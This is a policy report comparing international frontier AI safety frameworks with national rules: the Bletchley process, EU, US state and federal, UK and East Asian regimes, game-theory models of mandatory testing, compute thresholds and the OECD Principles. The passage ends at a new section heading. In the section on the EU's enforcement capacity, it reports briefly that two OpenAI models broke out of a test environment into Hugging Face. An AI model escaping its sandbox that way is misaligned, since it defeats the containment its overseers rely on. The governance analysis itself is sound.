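# International frameworks for frontier AI safety and their relation to national rules

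## What an international framework adds to national rules

International frameworks for frontier AI safety are standing arrangements for governments to jointly manage the risks of the most capable AI models. They range from shared declarations to treaties. They operate alongside national law, which still provides most of the regulation. A legislature sets duties for AI developers, and a regulator enforces them within one jurisdiction. But a company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access to it nearly everywhere, and the model can cause harm in countries that had no say over it.

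### The basic terms

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and explain a chemistry paper. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) similarly defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This threshold rises as models improve, which makes rules harder to draft, because a model that has fallen behind the frontier can still do everything it could do before. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to general models with capabilities sufficient to pose risks to public safety.

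A national regime is the set of laws, regulators and government programmes that a country, a US state or the European Union uses to govern frontier models. An international framework is any standing arrangement between governments on frontier AI safety.

Frameworks differ in how firmly they bind. Soft law consists of written commitments that states or companies accept politically but that no court enforces. It includes declarations, codes of conduct and most technical standards. A treaty binds states under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home. A framework convention falls between the two. It is legally a treaty, but it starts with broad obligations and leaves the detail to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human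 rights as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Even a treaty mostly binds governments and doesn't bind companies until a government writes its terms into national law, so no kind of framework replaces national rules.

### Bletchley and the "forward process"

People who work on these arrangements often use "forward process" to mean the agreed meetings, bodies and tasks through which governments continue to cooperate after a summit. The phrase comes from the British plan for the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 4 September, the UK government published five objectives for the meeting. The second was "a forward process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety", which was to work out how best to support national and international frameworks. The other four were a shared understanding of the risks, safety measures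 for individual organisations, joint research on evaluations and standards, and a showcase of good uses of AI. British officials deliberately limited the scope to misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing processes.

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* in 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it along with the EU, and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories call many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their agenda has two parts. The first is to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, and the second is to develop "respective risk-based policies". "Respective"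 means that each country keeps its own policy, and the signatories expect approaches to differ with national circumstances and law.

The UK government announced that the Declaration fulfilled the summit's objective of a forward process. That description is generous, because the governments agreed on an agenda, promised to support a research network and looked forward to meeting again in 2024, but created no body and accepted no duty they could be held to. A separate UK government statement on safety testing, from the same summit, was more specific about responsibilities. Each government is responsible for the overall AI framework in its own country. Governments also recognised a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators examine the frontier models developed on their territory, working with like-minded and capable governments "as appropriate". A country with no frontier developer therefore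 depends on what others choose to share with it.

The summits after the first, held in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, no longer had "safety" in their titles. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028.

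### Where national rules run out

The simplest reason to add international rules to national law is that harm crosses borders. Trager and colleagues list several routes. Developers sell access to models over the internet or publish them for anyone to download. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief can copy it exactly and carry it on ordinary storage. Someone can design a pathogen with a model's help in one country and release it in another. This reason applies only when a rule in another country could have prevented the harm. If the harm comes from tools that are already widely downloaded, both national and international rules come too late.

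National law can also fail to cover a model that never formally enters the country. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic with unusual hacking ability, raised this problem in spring 2026. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* examines whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that EU users can't access but that someone elsewhere uses to break into EU systems. The firm thinks Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market.

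Another worry is that if one country requires costly tests, developers will train their next models in a country with looser rules. This argument rests mostly on incentives and is easy to overstate, since data centres, power contracts and senior engineers do not relocate quickly, and a rule on sales in a large market applies wherever the developer is based. The threat to leave may matter more than any actual departure. Trager and colleagues expect governments to loosen rules to give their own firms an edge, which could happen without any company moving. But they also note that firms under strict rules have a reason to lobby for the same rules abroad, as US industry may have done when it supported the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

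One country may also be unable to see another's tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but does not regulate them, examined Anthropic's Mythos Preview and published an assessment. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the question of whether the EU's AI Office had any access at that point went unanswered. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party* quoted the Dutch cybersecurity agency as saying that the impact of the vulnerabilities the model had found was "difficult to verify without technical details". European Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for information and access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

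By September, Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model the institute had missed. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, said that an institute which relies on volunteers "has no teeth". The same article says this may be a single decision rather than a policy, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before. The EU's cybersecurity agency has since begun testing Mythos 5 and Astra, but neither the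 Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos the agency received, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

These episodes support two different remedies. Britain could deal with the September refusal on its own by making testing a legal condition of sale, if the company wants to sell there badly enough to comply. In the spring, one government had findings that its neighbours could not use, and only an arrangement between governments can fix that. Such an arrangement works only if the testing government is free to share its findings, which is doubtful when they include trade secrets or unpatched security holes.

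### A two-country game

The last reason is that a government may want careful testing but avoid requiring it, for fear of falling behind a rival that might not require it. We can model this as a game in which two countries, A and B, each decide whether to require developers to test frontier models before release. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B requires testing | B skips it |
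|---|---|---|
| **A requires testing** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. A does better by skipping in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both skip and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither a promise from B to test nor proof that B is keeping it changes A's choice, because A does best by skipping even when it is certain that B will test.

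Now suppose that a country which tests denies market access worth 2 to a country which does not. The 4 becomes a 2.

| | B requires testing | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires testing** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A skips it** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to test if B tests, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2, but still prefers to skip if B skips, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. The good outcome, where both test, and the bad one, where both skip, are therefore both stable. Which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt.

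Whether A does better by testing depends on *p*, its estimate of the probability that B will test. Testing earns A 3*p* on average, and skipping earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so testing is better when *p* is above one half. More generally, if the lost market access is worth *d*, testing is better when *p* is above 1/*d*. A penalty of 4 lowers the threshold to one quarter, while a penalty of 1 or less is never enough to make testing better. Trade barriers also hurt the country that imposes them. If enforcement reduces the lone tester's payoff from 0 to −1, the threshold for a penalty of 2 rises from one half to two thirds.

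Trager and colleagues propose a practical version of the arrangement in the second table. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions against minimum standards, and participating states would bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also withhold exports such as specialised chips from those jurisdictions. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines when that country's oversight falls short of international standards, and China accepts foreign flight crew licences only where they meet the same minimum. One option in the proposal would require a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified, which would make enforcement less dependent on political will. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market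 left, others might follow, which in the table would mean a return from 3, 3 to 1, 1.

The payoffs in the first table are assumptions, and governments may not actually face them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, where racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The result depends above all on how bad each state believes a loss of control would be, relative to the prize for winning. When the states are equally advanced and both believe it would be relatively mild, a race is the only stable outcome. If they believe it would be worse, they are in an assurance game, and if worse still, both pause out of self-interest without any agreement. The model also has an asymmetric case in which the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.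 Symmetrical tables like the ones above cannot show that case.

In any single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get only 1 each, so mutual caution leaves both worse off and there is no dilemma. The dilemma appears once the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Caution is therefore the better joint choice only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. A government that believes the risk is well below its own break-even point has no reason to want mutual caution, and no design of market access will make it a sincere partner. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game scenarios for testing AI models, treats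 capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Mandatory testing has features of both, so the choice of game probably has to be argued case by case.

### The case for leaving it to national law

National rules may differ for good reasons. Europeans have put more weight on privacy than Americans have, and that difference doesn't need an international agreement to resolve it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* describes the EU's approach as rights-based, China's as state-centric and that of the US as market-driven, with premises too far apart for easy consensus. Trager and colleagues accept much of this and ask only for minimum standards on threats to public safety. These differences are a strong argument against a uniform global code but a weak one against minimum standards, because the effects of a country's choice may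 stay mostly at home when the issue is privacy but are unlikely to when AI could help someone develop a pathogen. Agreeing on what the minimum standards should cover is harder. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) lists social stability alongside national security and misinformation among the concerns behind China's 2023 rules on generative AI, and a government that counts dissent as a safety risk will bring that view to the negotiations.

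National law can also move faster. Scholefield and colleagues review researchers who think a new AI treaty is infeasible in the near future because of geopolitical rivalry, diverging policies in the US, China and the EU, and the work needed to negotiate and ratify it. Those researchers prefer to strengthen the existing patchwork of soft law and institutions. National rules can spread without an international agreement. Trager and colleagues describe how the EU's 2016 data protection law shaped company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries, because firms wanted to keep their access to the European market.

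The argument from speed assumes that legislatures act quickly, but the EU took from 2021 to 2024 to get its AI Act from proposal to law. The British government went from published objectives to a signed declaration at Bletchley in two months, though this was easy to do quickly because nobody had to accept a duty. The argument from spread assumes that developers need the market in question. That need was weak for Mythos, a model that Anthropic never made generally available. Some general evidence supports the sceptics of treaties. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others whose title states that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. The same study found that treaties with a trade component did much better, which somewhat supports the penalty in the second table.

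Finally, a bad common rule spreads to every country that adopts it. If thirty countries adopt the same weak test, a dangerous model that passes in one will pass in all thirty. This risk matters because the people who would write the rule do not yet agree on basic quantities. Many proposals impose legal duties above a threshold of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scholefield and colleagues collected proposed thresholds for international agreements that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms also lower the right threshold over time, and one pair of researchers in their review would revise it as often as every couple of months. Few treaty bodies work at that pace. Tests are not a firmer basis for a rule, since the UK institute itself said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

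This objection depends on countries making different mistakes when left alone and learning from each other's. If they would instead copy the first big regulator, its errors would spread anyway, and there would be no shared forum for correcting them. The objection also depends on every common rule being a maximum. A minimum standard that is too low does limited damage, provided governments stay free to exceed it and do not use it as an excuse to do no more.

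### Five jobs for a framework

Whether there should be an international framework is too broad a question, because a framework can serve at least five purposes and the arguments above apply to some of them much more than to others.

The least controversial function of an international framework is to settle common terms. If the same event is a "serious incident" under one regime and a near miss under another, nobody can add up the reports. Common terms leave countries free to choose their own rules, although a definition that sets a number, such as a compute threshold, starts to act as a rule.

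The spring 2026 episode shows the need for an international framework to provide shared evidence, through joint assessments and test results in a form that a second government can use. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which 33 countries contributed, is the best-known attempt at a joint assessment. If evidence leads governments to see a loss of control as more harmful, they may move from a race to an assurance game without anyone threatening a market. Evidence could also lead them to see it as less harmful.

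Under an international framework, a government that learns of a dangerous failure in a model can warn other countries whose hospitals and banks use the same model. Such warnings require speed and trust, but they work even between countries whose laws have little in common.

Countries can go further by coordinating their rules, which need not be identical. They can aim for interoperability, which lets a developer use the evidence it prepared for one regulator to satisfy another. A further step is mutual recognition, where one authority accepts another's test as its own. Conditional market access is also a form of coordination. Most of the risk of spreading a bad rule comes from coordinating rules in these ways.

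The most demanding task for an international framework is to agree limits, under which no party will allow anyone to build or release certain models until some condition holds. The 0 in the table is most damaging here, because a country that honours a limit alone gives up the lead and still bears the risk from everyone else's models. Governments are unlikely to accept a limit unless they can verify that the others comply.

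## Comparing the national rules a framework must connect

Governments can connect their rules only if they know what those rules already require, so work on a framework starts with a map of the national regimes. For each regime, the map should show whom it covers, what triggers the duty, what the developer must do, which authority acts, what the penalty is and when the rules take effect. The map is best drawn from the legal text, because summaries leave out small differences that a regulator may later enforce. For example, California and New York require nearly identical safety documents, and a law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes them as identical. But California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them, so a short statement of principles might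 satisfy California's law but not New York's.

The table shows national rules as of early December 2026, except that the rows for China, South Korea and Japan show the rules as they took effect. A negotiator should check those three rows against later decrees.

| Regime | Who is covered | Trigger | Main duties | Authority and maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever based | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate risks; report serious incidents | AI Office; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
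| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report incidents and internal-use risks | Office of Emergency Services takes reports, Attorney General sues; $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Office in the Department of Financial Services, Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
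| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and independent audit | Emergency Management Agency, Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit 2028 |
| US federal framework | Developers that volunteer | Unpublished | Cybersecurity tests before release | No known penalty for refusing; Commerce Department has separate export-control powers | Finalised August 2026; start date undisclosed |
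| UK | Developers that agree to tests | None in law | Give access by agreement | AI Security Institute; none | Institute set up in 2023 |
| China | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Public offering; more duties if the service can sway public opinion | Security assessment, algorithm filing, content labels | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries; penalties under existing cyber and data laws | August 2023; labels September 2025 |
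| South Korea AI Basic Act | AI businesses serving the Korean market | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further criteria, for the safety duties | Identify, assess and mitigate risks; report the results | Ministry of Science and ICT; 30 million won | 22 January 2026 |
| Japan AI Promotion Act | Businesses that develop or use AI | None specific to frontier models | Cooperate with government measures | Cabinet-level AI headquarters; none | September 2025 |

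### What the EU and the US states require

The EU places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The AI Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Since 2 August, its AI Office has also been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order risk mitigation and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of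 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The state laws rely mostly on disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as versions of one template, and the texts support this. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such a model that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must manage "catastrophic risk", which is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological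 or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

A large developer in California must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. But the statute gives no official the power to approve a model, test it or take it off the market. The maximum penalty is also small for a large developer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to $1 million per violation in California, compared with up to €600 million under the EU rules.

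New York's legislature originally set fines at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million when it aligned the law with California's. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) goes beyond California's law in a few places. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and it must pay a share of the regulator's costs. The new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York's rules could diverge from California's without another vote in the legislature.

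Illinois added an annual audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the start date for audits as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later. The auditor checks whether the company has done what the law and its own framework require. The auditor does not test whether the model is dangerous, although a good one would probably notice if the company's tests were poor.

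The state laws are surprisingly strong on unreleased models. California requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The EU rules depend more on whether a model reaches the market, which is why lawyers argued over Mythos Preview in the spring. California's law may therefore be a better source of wording than the EU rules for a framework meant to cover unreleased models.

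The "in force" column can also mislead, because it shows when an authority may act but not whether it has the means to. The EU's model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

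The AI Office has since begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter summarised in the same newsletter, three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much compute they used. If they are right, the 10²⁵ trigger is only as reliable as the compute figures providers report.

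### The US federal case

President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what US companies may supply abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

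The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its AI testing framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a set of cybersecurity assessments that measure what a model could do in an attack before it is released. Labs may decline to take part. The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

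The Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice. This plausibly describes the pressure on companies. A lab that considers declining a test knows what happened to Anthropic in June, and it has no published rule to follow to avoid the same treatment. But licensing normally involves criteria, an application and some way to appeal, and there is no public sign of any of these here. The claim that a system exists also rests on only two cases, one forced withdrawal and one limited release.

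A map should therefore give the United States two federal entries, one for the written duty and one for what the government has done. As far as anyone outside can tell, there is no written duty. The government's actions matter a great deal to other countries because a decision in Washington can remove a model that their banks and hospitals use, and no published rule requires the US government to warn them.

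Congress may change this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the prospects of such bills, though each would still need the president's signature. Until a bill passes, it belongs in the notes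 to a comparison of national rules.

### The UK and East Asia

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey by a China-based international organisation, lists Chinese rules for particular kinds of service: generative AI, labels on generated content, human-like chat services and AI agents. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a Chinese lab uses only internally or sells only abroad. If a framework covered models above a certain number of FLOP, Chinese officials would have to compile a list of such models from scratch.

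South Korea's rules come closest to those of the American states. The decree under its AI Basic Act sets the threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, with some further criteria. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Japan's Act has no fines. The government can investigate and advise, and it publishes voluntary guidelines for business, most recently in March 2026.

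Comparing countries only by their legal duties would be misleading. The UK would rank near the bottom by legal force because its AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation. Yet the institute's first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. Other countries want this evidence, and few could produce it themselves. South Korea has a binding duty, but a negotiator can't tell from that whether the country has comparable evidence to share.

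The World Internet Conference survey is an attempt to measure this sort of capacity in 24 countries. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but fewer than 40 per cent had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and fewer than 30 per cent had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The survey relies on public information up to 31 August 2026, so a government that tests models in secret would look unprepared. Even so, the pattern suggests that many governments could agree to exchange test results before they have any.

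### A model between two thresholds

Compute thresholds look like the easiest part of the regimes to compare, because they are numbers. A standard estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore uses about

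6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 2.4 times the EU's figure and about a quarter of the figure in the three state laws. The state figure comes directly from the statutes. For the EU, AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* gives 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for the heavier duties. The Commission can change that number without a new law, so anyone relying on it should check that it is still current.

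If the developer sells this model in Europe, it must notify the Commission and assess the systemic risks, unless it can show that the model is an exception. If the developer has never trained a larger model, California's SB 53 requires nothing of it, not even the short transparency report. If a framework had governments exchange the risk assessments that their laws require, only Europe would have one to share for this model.

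The estimate depends on details that a negotiator could easily miss. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If our model activates 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters per token, the estimate drops to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. The state laws also count reinforcement learning done after the main training run, so a further 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations of it would bring the original model up to the state threshold.

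Which rules apply also depends on a developer's revenue and release plans. The next table shows how the EU and Californian rules apply to four hypothetical developers. In each case, the model is the largest the company has trained and, if released, is sold in both places.

| Model and developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, revenue $5 billion | Systemic-risk duties | None |
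| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue $300 million | Systemic-risk duties | Basic transparency report and incident reports; no safety framework |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue $5 billion | Systemic-risk duties | All duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue $5 billion, internal use only | Notification; the rest depends on whether the model counts as on the market | Safety framework and summaries of internal-use risk; no transparency report |

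Invented cases like these are an easy way to check a map. If two officials fill in the cells differently, the entry is not yet clear enough to use in negotiations.

### How a mapping goes wrong

The most common mistake in comparing these rules is to assume that a shared term has one meaning. In the state laws, "framework" means a company's own safety document, in the White House announcement it means a government testing programme, and diplomats use it for an agreement between states. The state laws define "frontier" by compute, while the World Internet Conference survey defines it by capability, sets no compute threshold and includes specialised models and robots built on them. Outside checks differ even more. California requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, Illinois requires an audit of compliance, and the EU's AI Office can evaluate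 the model itself. All three could be listed as "external assessment", but a government that accepted one in place of another would be accepting quite different evidence. "Incident report" also means different things under different rules, and the reporting deadlines differ.

Similar wording doesn't guarantee that one regime will accept another's paperwork. The three state laws have plenty of the "intentional overlap and consistency between rules" that *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) looks for, but they allow only limited reuse of evidence. In all three states, officials may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, and Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. None of these clauses mentions foreign law, so a report to the AI Office cannot replace a report to California. Published documents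 are easier to reuse because the states accept a transparency report that forms part of a larger document, so a company could publish one text for several regimes.

Because of revenue tests, some rules for frontier AI do not cover every frontier developer. Legislators included these tests to spare small companies, and a young firm with one expensive model may well have less capacity for paperwork, but a model's danger does not depend on last year's sales. A company that grows from $100 million to $2 billion in revenue during 2027 stays outside the "large" category until 2028, and a lab funded by investment or state money may never enter it, unless an affiliate has the revenue. In California and New York, smaller frontier developers still have some duties, such as reporting incidents, but the main penalty clauses name only large developers. A map that lists "frontier developers must report"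 and "fines up to $1 million" on the same row would wrongly suggest that these clauses also apply to smaller developers.

Governments cannot compare rules that are unpublished. A foreign government cannot tell whether the US cyber tests resemble those of the UK institute, whether passing them means anything, or which models the US government considers advanced enough to test. A comparison table should mark such rules "unpublished", because guesses from press reports get copied into later tables as fact, and negotiators should ask for disclosure early. The US government need not reveal the test questions, which could help attackers or let developers train for the test. A list of the risks tested, the kind of access evaluators receive and the consequences of a poor result would be enough to start a comparison.

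Thresholds that were sensible when legislators chose them also go out of date. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. Matching our model's abilities would then take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 0.6 × 10²⁵ after two, which is below the EU's threshold. In two years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and have no obligations under California's rules for it. Meanwhile, companies spend more on training, so ordinary models come to exceed the old threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments.

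No single threshold fixes both problems, because raising it would exempt more cheap but capable models and lowering it would cover more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Regulators can add a test of capability, but developers want to know which rules will apply before they start training, and such a test would make that harder. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking account of thresholds in international standards. An internationally agreed threshold could therefore inform California's rules, though the legislature would still have to act on the recommendation.

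## Starting from the OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima reporting framework

The regimes compared above have different triggers, duties and penalties, but several define artificial intelligence in nearly the same words, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. An international framework could start from the OECD AI Principles and this questionnaire, since governments have already agreed to both and the OECD already has staff to maintain them. But the principles predate today's frontier models, and the questionnaire's respondents include a Korean preparatory school as well as frontier developers such as OpenAI.

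### What the Principles contain

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society began work in September 2018, and ministers adopted the text on 22 May 2019. The term "OECD AI Principles" usually refers to both halves of the Recommendation.

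The first half of the OECD AI Principles contains five principles for "AI actors", which means everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including organisations that only deploy one. These actors should pursue inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, keep their systems robust, secure and safe, and be accountable for how they work. The second half makes five recommendations to governments: invest in research, build up shared resources such as data and computing, make policy that works alongside other countries' policy, train people and help workers through change, and cooperate internationally. Much of this is economic policy, and only one of the ten items has safety in its title.

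The 2019 version of the OECD principle on robustness, security and safety already said that systems should function appropriately in normal use and foreseeable misuse. When ministers revised the text on 3 May 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. They also added intentional misuse to the risks that AI actors should address and expanded the passage on managing risk at each phase of a system's life. The override clause is the closest the Principles come to addressing loss of control of a model. Its wording is soft, since mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate", and a company could claim to satisfy it with a shutdown procedure it has never tested on a model that works around restrictions.

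By December 2023, the 38 OECD members and eight other countries (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine) had adhered to the OECD AI Principles, according to an implementation report by the OECD (2024). Including the EU, there were 47 adherents when ministers adopted the revised principles in May 2024, according to the OECD's announcement (2024). China and India were not among them.

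Adhering to the OECD AI Principles obliges a state to do very little. The Principles are an OECD Recommendation, which does not bind members as a Decision would. Recommendations carry a political commitment and "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them". Adherents do not have to pass laws or meet deadlines. The only firm deadline is for an OECD committee, which must report on implementation by May 2029, within five years of the revision, and at least every ten years after that. In the meantime, the OECD invites national contact points to update a database of AI policies twice a year, and governments write their own entries.

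The OECD also publishes the OECD.AI Index, which assesses countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation. A high score may not reflect work on frontier safety, because a country can make progress on research funding, open data and worker training without testing any frontier models.

### How the wording travelled

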